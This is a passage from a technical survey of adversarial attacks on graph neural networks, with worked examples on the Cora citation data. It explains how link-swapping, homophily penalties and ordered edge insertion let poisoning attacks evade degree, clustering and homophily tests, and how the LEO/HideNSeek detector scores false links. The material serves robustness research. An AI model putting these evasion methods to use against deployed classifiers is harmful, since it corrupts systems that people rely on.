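For attributes, preserving how often each word occurs would not be enough. Two words that had never appeared in the same paper could suddenly do so, with hardly any effect on either word's frequency. Nettack therefore uses a network of words, in which $E_{ij}=1$ if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together in some paper and $d_j$ is the number of words that $j$ has appeared with. If $S_u$ is the set of words originally in paper $u$, the attacker may add word $i$ only if

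$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}>\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac1{d_j}.$$

The left side is the chance of reaching $i$ by picking one of the paper's words at random and then moving to a random word that has appeared with it. The right side is half the highest value this chance could take.

Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", which has appeared with 10 other words, and "approach", which has appeared with 100. The threshold is 0.0275. A new word that has appeared only with "bayesian" scores 0.05 and passes, while one that has appeared only with "approach" scores 0.005 and fails. Having appeared with a common word therefore does little to help a new word pass. Deleting words is always allowed, since it creates no new combinations.

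Without the rule, the words that Nettack changed most often in neural-network papers included "david", which had never occurred in that class, and "efforts", which had occurred twice. With the rule, they included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". These words look far more natural, but they are also the vocabulary of probabilistic models, another of Cora's subjects. Where the attack added them, the rule had led it to add real evidence for a different class instead of meaningless words.

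### Comparing whole distributions

The likelihood-ratio test reduces the degree distribution to a single exponent. A two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the full distributions. If $F_G(x)$ is the share of nodes whose value is at most $x$, the statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D=\max_x\big|F_G(x)-F_{\hat G}(x)\big|.$$

Hussain and colleagues applied this test to degrees and local clustering coefficients, according to *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A node's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked. A node with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours, so if three pairs are linked, the coefficient is 0.5. Adding a fifth neighbour with no links to the other four raises the number of pairs to ten and lowers the coefficient to 0.3. False links between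 distant parts of a graph therefore tend to reduce clustering.

For two graphs of 2,485 nodes, the usual 5% threshold is a gap of about 0.039. To exceed it on degrees, an attack has to move about 96 papers past the same value, for instance from one link to two. An attack that gave 506 poorly connected papers one more link each would probably exceed the threshold. However, $D$ records only the largest gap, so smaller shifts at other values don't increase it, and two papers that trade degrees leave it unchanged. The degree test is also nearly useless against single-node attacks, because five edits to one target's links change the degrees of at most six papers.

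### Homophily and injected nodes

Degrees and clustering ignore what the nodes contain. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, proposed a statistic that compares each node with its neighbours. Their node-centred homophily is

$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}(r_u,X_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}X_j,$$

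where $N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. It needs no labels, unlike the share of links within a class. An attack satisfies "homophily unnoticeability" if the distribution of $h_u$ over the graph moves by no more than a set amount.

Chen and colleagues study graph injection, in which the attacker can add new nodes but cannot change existing links. The usual limits cap the number of new nodes and the links each may have, and keep every attribute between the lowest and highest values in the original graph. Within that range, the attacker can combine attributes freely. Chen and colleagues prove that, against a simplified, undefended GCN, an optimal injection attack with no larger a budget can do at least as much damage as optimal link editing. Instead of adding a false link between $u$ and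 $v$, the attacker inserts a node $w$ linked to both, with attributes chosen to have the same effect on $u$. The attacker then adjusts those attributes to do more harm.

The same freedom makes the attack easier to detect. Chen and colleagues show that further adjustments never make $w$ more similar to $u$. For example, a node with attributes (1, 0) and two neighbours just like it, each with two links, has a homophily of 1. Attaching an injected node with attributes (0, 1) and no other links lowers this to 0.82. Changing the injected node's attributes to (−1, 1) lowers it to 0.38 and reduces the injected node's own homophily from 0 to −0.71. A defender can then delete links between dissimilar nodes. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable cut-off makes injection no more harmful than link editing, although the proof assumes that all nodes of a class have identical attributes.

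A hard limit on homophily would not work well for the attacker, because unrestricted optimisation pushes the injected links so far out that the limit would remove them all. Chen and colleagues therefore add a soft penalty to the loss that the attacker minimises:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(\hat G)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{atk}}}h_u.$$

Here $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes, $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is lower when the model makes more errors, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for injected nodes that look out of place. The attacks tested with this penalty include PGD, which here attaches new nodes at random and optimises their attributes, and TDGIA, which chooses the attachment points by a heuristic. The table gives the highest accuracy, in percent, achieved by any defence that prunes links between dissimilar nodes. The Computers dataset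 is a network of products that people buy together.

| Graph | No attack | PGD | PGD with penalty | TDGIA | TDGIA with penalty | Network that ignores links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.1 | 52.6 | 83.4 | 57.0 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer | 74.9 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 84.9 | 79.3 | 88.3 | 74.8 | 84.1 |

On Cora, pruning removed almost all of the original attacks' effect. When the attacker also took homophily into account, the best pruning defence did worse than a network that ignores links. Defences that added layer normalisation or adversarial training were more robust, and the best reached 78.0% accuracy on Cora against PGD with the homophily penalty.

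The penalty differs slightly from the definition. It favours injected nodes that are as similar to their neighbours as possible, whereas the definition requires an unchanged distribution, and a node that matches its neighbours too well would also stand out. *Distrack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the definition by penalising any difference between the two homophily distributions, in attacks that edit existing links and attributes.

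However, the homophily distribution may restrict such attacks very little. Chen and colleagues themselves found that link editing changed it only slightly. Gosch and colleagues argue informally that their $\ell_2$-weak attack, which links a target to the most similar nodes of the other class, can change the target's class while barely changing its homophily. A large enough graph will usually contain enough such nodes for the attack.

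### Swapping the ends of two links

The clearest counterexample to the degree tests is the exchange of links between theory and neural-network papers described earlier. Gosch and colleagues write it as replacing $(i,j)$ and $(u,v)$ with $(i,v)$ and $(u,j)$, provided neither new link already exists.

| Paper | Subject | Neighbour lost | Neighbour gained | Change in degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ | Theory | $j$ (theory) | $v$ (neural networks) | 0 |
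| $j$ | Theory | $i$ (theory) | $u$ (neural networks) | 0 |
| $u$ | Neural networks | $v$ (neural networks) | $j$ (theory) | 0 |
| $v$ | Neural networks | $u$ (neural networks) | $i$ (theory) | 0 |

Since a swap changes no degrees, $\Lambda=0$ and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for degrees is 0 after any number of swaps. If neither old link belonged to a triangle and neither new link completes one, every clustering coefficient also stays the same. Gosch and colleagues note that swapping links whose ends have matching degrees also preserves degree assortativity, the tendency of well-connected nodes to link to one another.

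Swaps that keep the degrees fixed can still change the papers' meaning. In the CSBM, one swap lowers a node's log-odds as much as adding two links to the other class. In the earlier example, a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other. The first swap cuts the probability of the original class from 0.95 to 0.50 and a second cuts it to 0.05, while the node still has four links. No other link edits would change the Bayes-optimal answer faster, so keeping the degrees fixed does not slow the attacker down.

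Each swap uses four edits, so a 5% budget on Cora allows 65 swaps. If every swap replaces links within a subject with links across subjects, the share of links within subjects falls only from 0.81 to about 0.79. But if $i$ and $u$ have no other links in every swap, 130 papers end up with their only neighbour in a different subject. With no limit on edits, an attacker could continue until a homophilous graph became heterophilous, and random swaps would eventually destroy the original structure.

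Chen and colleagues give an even simpler example. Shuffling the attributes among the nodes while leaving every link in place keeps the degree distribution the same but completely changes the graph's meaning. Their homophily statistic would normally detect the shuffle. It would also detect many swaps, unless the attacker chose papers from different subjects that use similar words.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

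Yuan and colleagues call constraints of this kind "necessary but not sufficient" for preserving semantics. The swap confirms that the constraints are not sufficient, but they are not necessary either. Adding twenty links from a theory paper to other theory papers would exceed any reasonable local budget, yet it would make the paper's subject clearer.

| Constraint | A violation that preserves meaning | A permitted edit that can change it |
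|---|---|---|
| Global budget | Adding many links within classes | Spending the edits on a few poorly connected nodes |
| Local budget | Adding many links to a node's own class | Adding links until the other class outnumbers its own |
| Degree tests | Adding many links within classes | Swapping links across classes |
| Clustering test | Completing many triangles within a class | Swapping links that belong to no triangle |
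| Word co-occurrence | Adding one odd word, such as "david" | Deleting the words typical of the class |
| Homophily distribution | Replacing neighbours by more similar ones of the same class | Linking to members of the other class with similar words |

A local budget is sufficient if it is small enough for the node. The node in the swap example keeps its class after any single link edit, as long as its attributes are uninformative. Other nodes change class after one edit, so a safe budget would have to vary by node. Setting it would require the reference classifier that the budget was supposed to replace.

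Defenders still have good reasons to use these constraints. They take little compute to check. Nettack, for example, can update its degree test in constant time after each candidate edit, without labels. They also reflect checks that an operator might run, although Jo and colleagues found that attackers can satisfy them while giving up little.

A defender who has a complete copy of the original graph could list the changed links, so summary statistics are mainly useful when the graph also changes for legitimate reasons or when the copy is incomplete. Poisoning is even harder to detect because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the defender may have no clean graph to compare with. They add that training accuracy does not reveal poisoning, since a GCN reached nearly 100% on Cora's training papers even when all the labels were random.

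The most persuasive reason for a constraint is that it makes tests of defences more reliable. An unconstrained attack may use a shortcut that a careful adversary would avoid, such as making medical papers cite large numbers of linguistics papers. A defence that blocks only that shortcut then looks robust. On Cora, the pruning defences seemed to lose less than three percentage points to injected nodes until the homophily penalty removed the shortcut.

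## Why edits that change a node's meaning tend to show

An attacker can leave a graph's degrees intact and still change what many nodes mean. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, argue that strong attacks nevertheless follow a pattern that is easy to observe. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Strong attacks mostly add links between classes.
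2. In a homophilous graph such links are rare, and they join nodes with dissimilar attributes.
3. A defender can therefore find them.

In the CSBM, adding links between classes also changes a node's class at least as fast as any other method. If the argument holds, attacks that change meaning should be easier to detect than attacks that preserve it.

### Why gradients favour new links between classes

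Evidence from homophilous graphs suggests that attackers mostly make edits that lower homophily. Zügner and Günnemann found that 71.4% of the edits Meta-Self made to Cora-ML added a link between classes and 15.3% deleted one within a class, both of which lower homophily. The remaining 13.3% raised it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, allowed Nettack one edit per target on three citation networks. All 424 effective edits lowered homophily, and 423 of them were additions.

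Liu and colleagues explain the preference with label propagation. Take a node with $n_1$ neighbours of its own class and $n_2$ of another, where $n_1>n_2$. The method's confidence in the right class is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so suppose the attacker can either add a link of weight $\delta$ to the other class or weaken a link to the node's own class by $\delta$. The confidence becomes

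$$p_{\text{add}}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta},\qquad p_{\text{del}}=\frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta},$$

and the difference is

$$p_{\text{add}}-p_{\text{del}}=\frac{\delta\,(n_2-n_1+\delta)}{(n_1+n_2)^2-\delta^2}.$$

For small $\delta$ this is negative, so adding does more harm than deleting. The two slopes are in the ratio $n_1:n_2$, so for a node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, adding looks three times as effective as deleting. If all of a node's neighbours share its class, weakening one of several links has no effect, because the average over the rest stays the same.

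Additions and deletions affect the Bayes-optimal classifier equally, because its output depends on the difference between the two counts, which either edit reduces by one. Label propagation depends on their proportions instead. Gradients therefore favour additions because the model averages, not because additions change a node's meaning more. Attackers also have far more additions to choose from, since a typical Cora paper has only about three links to its own subject that they could delete, but well over a thousand papers on other subjects that they could link it to.

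Label propagation is much simpler than a graph neural network. Liu and colleagues extend the result to an idealised graph, but they do not fully prove it for trained models. Zhu and colleagues prove something similar for a two-layer linear network, assuming that nodes near the target have equal degrees and that attributes reveal the class. Under these assumptions, only edits that lower homophily help the attacker on a homophilous graph.

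Edits that lower homophily do not necessarily do much damage. DICE makes only such edits, but it picks them at random. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, it raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Meta-Self raised it to 24.5%.

The difference between the two attacks may be how dissimilar the joined nodes are. Averaging over neighbours blurs differences between nodes, so an ordinary GCN surrogate makes those differences hard for the attacker to detect. Liu and colleagues built a surrogate that also passes the original attributes forward unaveraged. Their attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 68.2%, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier attack in their comparison. *Sparse but Strong* (2023) likewise found that PGD tends to connect Citeseer papers with very different attributes.

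### How far homophily falls

If a graph has $|E|$ links, of which a share $h$ join nodes of the same class, then adding $\Delta$ links between classes leaves the number of same-class links at $h|E|$ and raises the total to $|E|+\Delta$. Homophily therefore falls by

$$h-\frac{h|E|}{|E|+\Delta}=h\,\frac{\Delta}{|E|+\Delta}.$$

For Cora, with $h=0.81$ and a 5% budget, the formula gives a fall in $h$ of 0.039. Liu and colleagues measured a fall of 0.042, from 0.744 to 0.702, on their version of Cora. Starting from 0.744, the formula gives a fall of only 0.035, and no mix of additions and deletions within the budget could produce a larger one, so their measurement must be based on a slightly different count of links.

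Someone who knows the graph's original homophily can see that it has fallen by 0.04, but an operator who has only the poisoned graph has no reason to find a value of 0.77 suspicious.

### One ratio for meaning and visibility

In the CSBM, $p/q$ is the ratio of the link probability for two nodes of the same class to that for two nodes of different classes, about 4.3 in the standard setting. This ratio determines both how far a link moves a node's class and how unusual the link looks. Each link added to the other class divides the odds of the original class by roughly $p/q$, because the link is that much less likely if the node belongs to its original class. For a defender who knows both classes, the link is also less likely than a same-class link by this factor. With two equally large classes, $p/q$ equals $h/(1-h)$, so each false link changes the odds more and stands out more in a more homophilous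 graph.

A factor of 4.3 helps a defender narrow the search for false links, but not identify them with certainty. Cora has about 1,000 genuine links between subjects. If an attacker adds 263 false ones, 21% of all links between subjects are false, compared with 5% of links overall. A defender who knew every paper's subject and flagged every link between subjects would catch all the false ones but would be wrong about four flags in five. That error rate may be acceptable to someone who only wants to repair the model, because removing a genuine link between subjects usually strengthens the evidence for the right class.

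The defender also does not know the classes, which is a harder problem. Suppose the node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, and the attacker links it to three more of the other class. The other class, now with four neighbours, becomes the node's most likely class. This changes the node's meaning, and it also leads a defender who infers the class from the links to treat the three original same-class links as the anomalies.

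The defender therefore needs evidence the attacker has not altered, usually the attributes. In the synthetic graphs of Gosch and colleagues, the average squared distance between the attributes of two nodes is 42 if they share a class and $42+K^2$ if they do not. The distances between same-class pairs have a standard deviation of about 13. At $K=1$, where three edits can change the class of almost half the nodes, the averages are 42 and 43, so distance is nearly useless for finding false links. At $K=5$ they are 42 and 67, a useful gap, but false links matter less there because three edits can change the class of only 1.7% of nodes. Learning which attributes separate the classes can work better than using raw distance, but at $K=1$ even the best classifier based on attributes alone is right only 68% of the time.

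A link's position in the network is not much help in identifying adversarial links either. Zügner and Günnemann compared the links that Meta-Self added with the original ones by the degrees of their end nodes, the number of shortest paths through them, and how far apart the two nodes had been before they were linked. They found no clear difference, though Meta-Self had a slight tendency to join distant nodes with few links. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) also concluded that degrees alone do not identify adversarial links.

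### Deleting links instead

Deleting a link within a class moves the log-odds as much as adding one between classes, but it leaves no link for the defender to inspect. The missing link doesn't stand out either, because almost all pairs of nodes in a sparse graph are unlinked, even within a class. Deletion also disturbs homophily less. With a 5% budget on Cora, deleting only links between papers on the same subject lowers homophily by 0.010, about a quarter of the drop that additions cause.

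For the node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, any three of the most effective edits reduce the probability of its original class from 0.95 to 0.19. The last column gives the share of nodes in an unattacked CSBM graph that would have the resulting neighbourhood by chance.

| Edits | Neighbours afterwards (own class / other) | Share of unattacked nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 1 | 7.9% |
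| Add three | 3 / 4 | 0.1% |
| Add two, delete one | 2 / 3 | 0.7% |
| Add one, delete two | 1 / 2 | 1.7% |
| Delete three | 0 / 1 | 1.5% |

All the altered neighbourhoods are less common than the original, but the one made only by deletion is about eleven times as common as the one made only by addition. Even on clean synthetic graphs, the best classifier that sees only links misclassifies about one node in ten, so a defender cannot treat a neighbourhood that points to the wrong class as proof of an attack.

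Deleting links can also expose an attack. Nodes have few links to delete, and removing the last one isolates the node. *DeepInsight* (2021) found that GradArgmax left most of its targets isolated in three citation networks. Such nodes are easy to spot where isolated nodes are otherwise unusual. Deletions can also break up triangles. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, DICE made 128 deletions and 125 additions to Cora and lowered the average clustering coefficient from 0.238 to 0.217. A stronger attack that made 255 additions and no deletions lowered it only to 0.231. A defender who has statistics from before the attack might notice the change, but would not learn from it which links are missing.

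Deletion also tends to do less damage than addition. *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (2022) tested methods that summarise each node's position in the network as a vector, and found that additions reduced classification performance more than deletions at a 20% budget. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose addition, the more visible edit, if they care more about damage than about avoiding detection.

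### When links between classes are normal

The ratio $p/q$ also predicts what happens without homophily. If $p=q$, a link carries no evidence about class, so adding one neither changes a node's meaning nor looks unusual. If $q$ is larger than $p$, links within a class are the rare ones, and adding them changes a node's class. These edits are still visible, but only to a defender who knows to look for unusual links within a class rather than between classes. *Beyond Homophily* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct hidden links, shows that strong heterophily can make similarity a misleading signal.

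Strong attacks do not simply reverse in this way. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, adding a link between classes still harms a heterophilous target when either end has few links. A neighbour with few links passes on mostly its own attributes, but one with many links passes on mostly the attributes of its own neighbours, most of which belong to other classes in such a graph. Adding a link within a class helps the attacker only if both ends have many links and homophily is low enough. For example, with five classes and a target that has eight links, the other node needs at least eight.

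They then ran the one-edit version of Nettack on two networks without homophily: FB100, a social network with two classes and a homophily of 0.53, and Snap, a patent network with five classes and a homophily of 0.13. Every effective edit added a link between a target and another node. Only 50% of these links on FB100 and 65% on Snap joined nodes whose true classes differed, but all of them joined nodes that a GCN had predicted to be in different classes.

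On FB100, a defender who knew every true class would therefore find nothing odd about half of the harmful links. These links also change little meaning. If the two classes are about equally large, $p/q$ is 1.13, and one added link between classes lowers the log-odds by 0.12, a twelfth of the effect in the standard setting. The attack works by exploiting the model's mistakes. A defence that looks for dissimilar neighbours therefore has little evidence to use. When Nettack could make as many edits as each target had links, GNNGuard classified 58% of the targets correctly on Cora and under 1% on FB100.

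### Attacks that leave homophily alone

Even on highly homophilous data, a strong attack does not have to lower homophily. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked models in which every node can draw on every other node, not only its neighbours. In some tests, the model had to decide whether a news article was fake from a graph of users who had retweeted it. The attacker could attach users from other graphs, with their real attributes, as long as the result was still a valid retweet tree.

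With a 10% budget, these attacks cut the accuracy of one model, Graphormer, from 98% to 38% on celebrity news. Yet Foth and colleagues compared each node with its neighbours, using Chen and colleagues' similarity measure, and found no significant shift towards lower homophily at budgets of 5% or 25%. On the celebrity graphs, larger budgets even raised homophily for most models. No node in any attacked graph had lower homophily than the lowest in the training graphs, so a simple cut-off would have removed nothing.

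Foth and colleagues give two reasons. The attacker could not invent attributes, and invented attributes make many injected nodes conspicuous. The data were also so homophilous that added users mostly resembled their neighbours. Foth and colleagues further infer that the models rely on differences this similarity measure does not capture. *Devil's Hand* (2025) similarly reports that injecting fake users into a system that learns from deliberately noisy data did not significantly change the homophily distribution.

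The retweet result shows that strong attacks do not always disturb homophily, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that change meaning. The model classifies whole graphs, so no individual user has a class for the attacker to change, and a few more retweets do not make a true story false. The attack therefore probably preserved the right answer. If so, it preserved meaning and was hard to detect by this measure, as one would expect from the original argument.

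### A narrower claim

Edits that change a node's meaning show most reliably in that node's neighbourhood. The drop in the whole graph's homophily depends only on how many links the attacker adds between classes. On Cora, 263 such links lower homophily by 0.039 whether the attacker adds one each to 263 papers or three each to about 88. In the CSBM, a target that starts with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other keeps its class after the attacker adds one such link, but loses it after three. Each link is equally unusual in both cases, but 2.9% of unattacked nodes have the neighbourhood that results from one added link, and only 0.1% have the one that results from three.

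In a homophilous graph, an attacker who changes a node's class by adding links gives it unusually many neighbours from another class. A defender can often detect this if the attributes or other unaltered evidence reveal the classes. The trace is weaker when the attacker deletes links, and neighbours with similar attributes can hide it.

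## Measuring how noticeable an attack is

An attack is stealthy only relative to a particular defender. An attacker who checks only the degree distribution, for example, assumes that the defender looks only at degrees. Jo and colleagues tested four common statistics and found that attackers could satisfy all of them while giving up little. They then proposed HideNSeek, which assumes a better-equipped defender and rates an attack by how well a trained model can tell the added links from the original ones.

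### Two weaknesses of the older measures

The four statistics were the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gaps for degrees, clustering coefficients and node-centred homophily, and the likelihood-ratio test on degrees. For each one, Jo and colleagues built an adaptive attack on Cora. The attacker first used PGD to select four times as many candidate links as the budget allowed, without considering how noticeable they were. The attacker then added these candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one that kept the statistic lowest, until the budget ran out. The budgets ranged from 4% to 20% of Cora's links.

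Choosing links this way cut the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four statistics. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on accuracy, and it became slightly more damaging against the clustering and likelihood-ratio measures. Jo and colleagues call a measure bypassable if an attacker can lower it sharply while keeping most of the attack's effect.

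This can happen with degrees, for example. Suppose an attacker adds 100 links to Cora, joining 200 different papers that had one link each. Each paper now has two links, so the gap is 200/2,708, or 0.074, twice the usual 5% threshold of 0.037. If the attacker instead picks equal numbers of papers with one, two, three and four links, only 50 papers move past any one value, and the gap is 0.018. The test no longer detects the attack, although the graph contains just as many false links.

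The second weakness, which Jo and colleagues call overlooking, is that a measure may stay near zero until an attack is very large. They gave the attacker a list of PGD links equal to 20% of Cora's links and again added the least noticeable ones first. The four scores stayed near zero until the added links equalled between 5% and 12% of Cora's links. None was statistically significant below 10%, which is about 528 false links.

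For example, an attacker might choose 40 papers that each have a single link and connect each one to two papers on other subjects. Each of the 40 then has more neighbours outside its subject than inside it. If the newly linked papers are well connected and vary in degree, the gap in the degree distribution is only about 0.015.

The 10% figure depends partly on the threshold, for which Jo and colleagues used the conventional 5% significance level. A defender who adopted Nettack's far stricter limit on the likelihood ratio could react much earlier but would get more false alarms. The bypassing result is stronger because it does not depend on any threshold.

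A measure can be bypassable and still register an attack. Suppose an unattacked graph scores 0, and an attacker with very few links can cut the score from 0.8 to 0.4 without giving anything up. This makes the measure bypassable, but the attack still registers because 0.4 is well above 0.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) provide an independent example of a statistic that an attacker can bypass. They attacked a model for detecting laundering patterns in synthetic networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 transactions. The attacker could redirect 10% of the transactions. A small penalty for changing the number of short cycles, in which money returns to its sender after two or three transfers, greatly reduced the change in those counts but raised the model's score under attack by less than one point.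 They treat the penalty as a way to make attacks more plausible, but the result also means that monitoring short cycles would barely hinder an attacker. They warn that monitoring other statistics might still reveal the attack.

Newer attack papers still rely on the older statistics. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), for instance, measures structural stealth by changes in node degrees and in the similarity between nodes and their neighbours.

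### Learning what a genuine link looks like

HideNSeek relies on a model called LEO, short for "learnable edge scorer". LEO gives each pair of nodes a score for how likely the two were to be linked in the original graph, so a low score marks a suspicious link. It combines three modules:

1. A graph neural network passes messages over the attacked graph and scores each pair from the two nodes' vectors.
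2. A second network builds a graph of its own by linking nodes with similar vectors, and passes messages over that graph instead. This makes it less dependent on links that an attacker may have added.
3. A proximity module compares the two nodes directly, for example by the cosine similarity of their attributes.

With $s_G$, $s_S$ and $s_P$ for the three scores, the final score is

$$f(u,v)=a_G\,s_G(u,v)+a_S\,s_S(u,v)+a_P\,s_P(u,v).$$

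The weights $a_G$, $a_S$ and $a_P$ are positive and add up to one. A small neural network computes them separately for each pair, so LEO can rely mainly on words for one link and on graph structure for another.

LEO sees only the attacked graph in training, and nobody tells it which links are false. It therefore treats every existing link as a positive example and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs as negative examples. After an attack that adds 10% to Cora's links, about one positive example in eleven is false. To limit the damage, LEO drops the lowest-scoring positives in each round of training and learns only from the top $k$ per cent. If $T_p(k)$ is the set of positives it keeps, $T_n$ the set of negatives and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss, LEO minimises

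$$\sum_{(u,v)\in T_p(k)}\ell\big(f(u,v),1\big)+\sum_{(u,v)\in T_n}\ell\big(f(u,v),0\big),$$

together with similar terms for each module. Jo and colleagues do not filter the negatives, because the few links an attacker deletes are a tiny share of all unlinked pairs.

The filter helps only if false links tend to score low before LEO learns to reproduce them. It probably also discards some genuine links between dissimilar papers, which would train LEO to score such links low. LEO learns to distinguish linked pairs from random negatives, so it should detect a false link most easily when the link resembles a random pair.

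### Turning edge scores into one number

HideNSeek summarises LEO's scores with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of original links that score above a threshold against the share of attack links that do, as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen original link scores higher than a randomly chosen attack link. A value of 0.5 means LEO does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two kinds of link perfectly, so a higher value means a more noticeable attack.

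Take a graph with four original links and two attack links:

| LEO score | Link | Share of original links passed | Share of attack links passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Original | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Original | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Attack | 2/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | Original | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | Original | 4/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | Attack | 4/4 | 2/2 |

The curve has a height of 1/2 over the first half of the horizontal axis and 1 over the second half, so the area under it is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Comparing pairs also gives 0.75, because two original links score above the first attack link and four score above the second, which makes six of the eight possible pairs.

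AUROC does not depend on how rare the attack links are. If the graph had ten copies of each original link, the result would still be 0.75. HideNSeek can therefore detect small attacks. When an attacker added only 2% more links, its score was clearly raised in most cases, while the older measures stayed near zero. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, however, tests whether the graph as a whole has changed, whereas AUROC measures how well LEO can separate the attack links from the original ones once a change is assumed. An attack that adds a single link can therefore score 1.

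Computing the score also requires the original graph, to identify which links are false. Attackers and researchers have that graph, but a defender who had it would not need a detector. HideNSeek is therefore a measure for comparing attacks. A defender can use LEO to rank links without the original graph, but cannot tell from the ranking whether an attack took place, because some links will rank lowest even in a clean graph.

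The rarity of attack links still matters to that defender. LEO's AUROC for PGD on Cora is 0.874. If the scores of both kinds of link followed bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the false links would also mean flagging 22% of the genuine ones. With 528 false links, the defender would catch 422 and wrongly flag about 1,150 genuine links. With 106 false links, a 2% attack, the defender would catch only 85 and wrongly flag just as many genuine links, but the AUROC would be the same. For this reason, Heijmans and colleagues, who study laundering patterns that are also rare, use the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it falls as false alarms increase relative to correct flags.

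The score barely covers deletions. A deleted link remains in the ranking as an original link, and only added links count as attack links. If an attacker only deletes links, there are no attack links to compare with the original ones, so the AUROC is undefined. LEO can score unlinked pairs and might help to find missing links, but HideNSeek does not measure how well it would find them.

### Results on six networks

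Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other ways of scoring links, including cosine similarity, simple models based on degrees, clustering or homophily, and several graph neural networks. The attackers in these tests changed 10% of the links. The six networks were three citation networks, a social network of music listeners (LastFMAsia), and two networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel). The Wikipedia networks are heterophilous, with only 24% and 21% of links joining pages of the same class. The table gives LEO's AUROC, with the best competitor's score in brackets where it was higher.

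| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | LastFMAsia | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| DICE | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.960 | 0.938 (0.947) |
| PGD | 0.874 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.853 (0.896) | 0.880 (0.943) | 0.926 (0.955) |
| Structack | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.939 | 0.968 | – |
| Metattack | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.856 | – | 0.963 | 0.970 (0.972) |

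LEO did best in 23 of the 28 settings, including one tie. Structack could not make enough edits on Squirrel, and Metattack ran out of memory on LastFMAsia.

In three of the five cases where another method beat LEO, the attack was PGD. On Chameleon, six competitors beat LEO, and the simple degree-based model did best. The same model scored 0.252 against PGD on LastFMAsia, which means it ranked false links above genuine ones about three times out of four. A defender who relied on degrees could not know in advance which result to expect. LEO's main advantage is its consistency, since its lowest score on any network was 0.853.

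Cosine similarity fails more predictably. Against PGD it scored 0.809 on Cora but only 0.586 on Chameleon and 0.524 on Squirrel, where genuine links often join dissimilar pages. LEO still reached 0.880 and 0.926 on these two. A method based on a low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix, which keeps only its main patterns, did better, with 0.913 and 0.943. Heterophily therefore makes false links hard to detect by looking for dissimilar attributes, but not necessarily by looking at structure. Density may also help the structural methods, since the average page has about 20 links in Chameleon and 42 in Squirrel, compared with 3.9 for the average paper in Cora.

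On Cora, weak attacks were about as visible as strong ones. Random links and Metattack both scored 0.894, although Metattack does far more damage to models trained on the attacked graph. The two gradient-based attacks, PGD and Metattack, choose links for the damage they do. Across all the networks, their links were harder for LEO to detect than random links in eight of eleven comparisons, equally hard in one and easier in two.

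These scores do not measure how much meaning an attack changes, because HideNSeek ranks links without checking whether any node's class has changed. Three added links can change a node's class where one would not, but if the links look equally suspicious, the AUROC is the same in both cases. Even a harmless false link between two papers on the same subject counts as an attack link.

Jo and colleagues then tested whether attackers could bypass HideNSeek. They took the links that PGD had selected and let the attacker add them in whatever order kept the score lowest. HideNSeek was consistently harder to bypass than the four older measures. On LastFMAsia, the average reduction in score that an attacker could achieve at equal accuracy was 85% smaller than for the next-best measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on degrees. But this is a mild test, because PGD had selected the links without taking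 LEO into account. An attacker who designed links to evade LEO might do considerably better. Jo and colleagues examine other adaptive attacks in an online appendix, but no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison.

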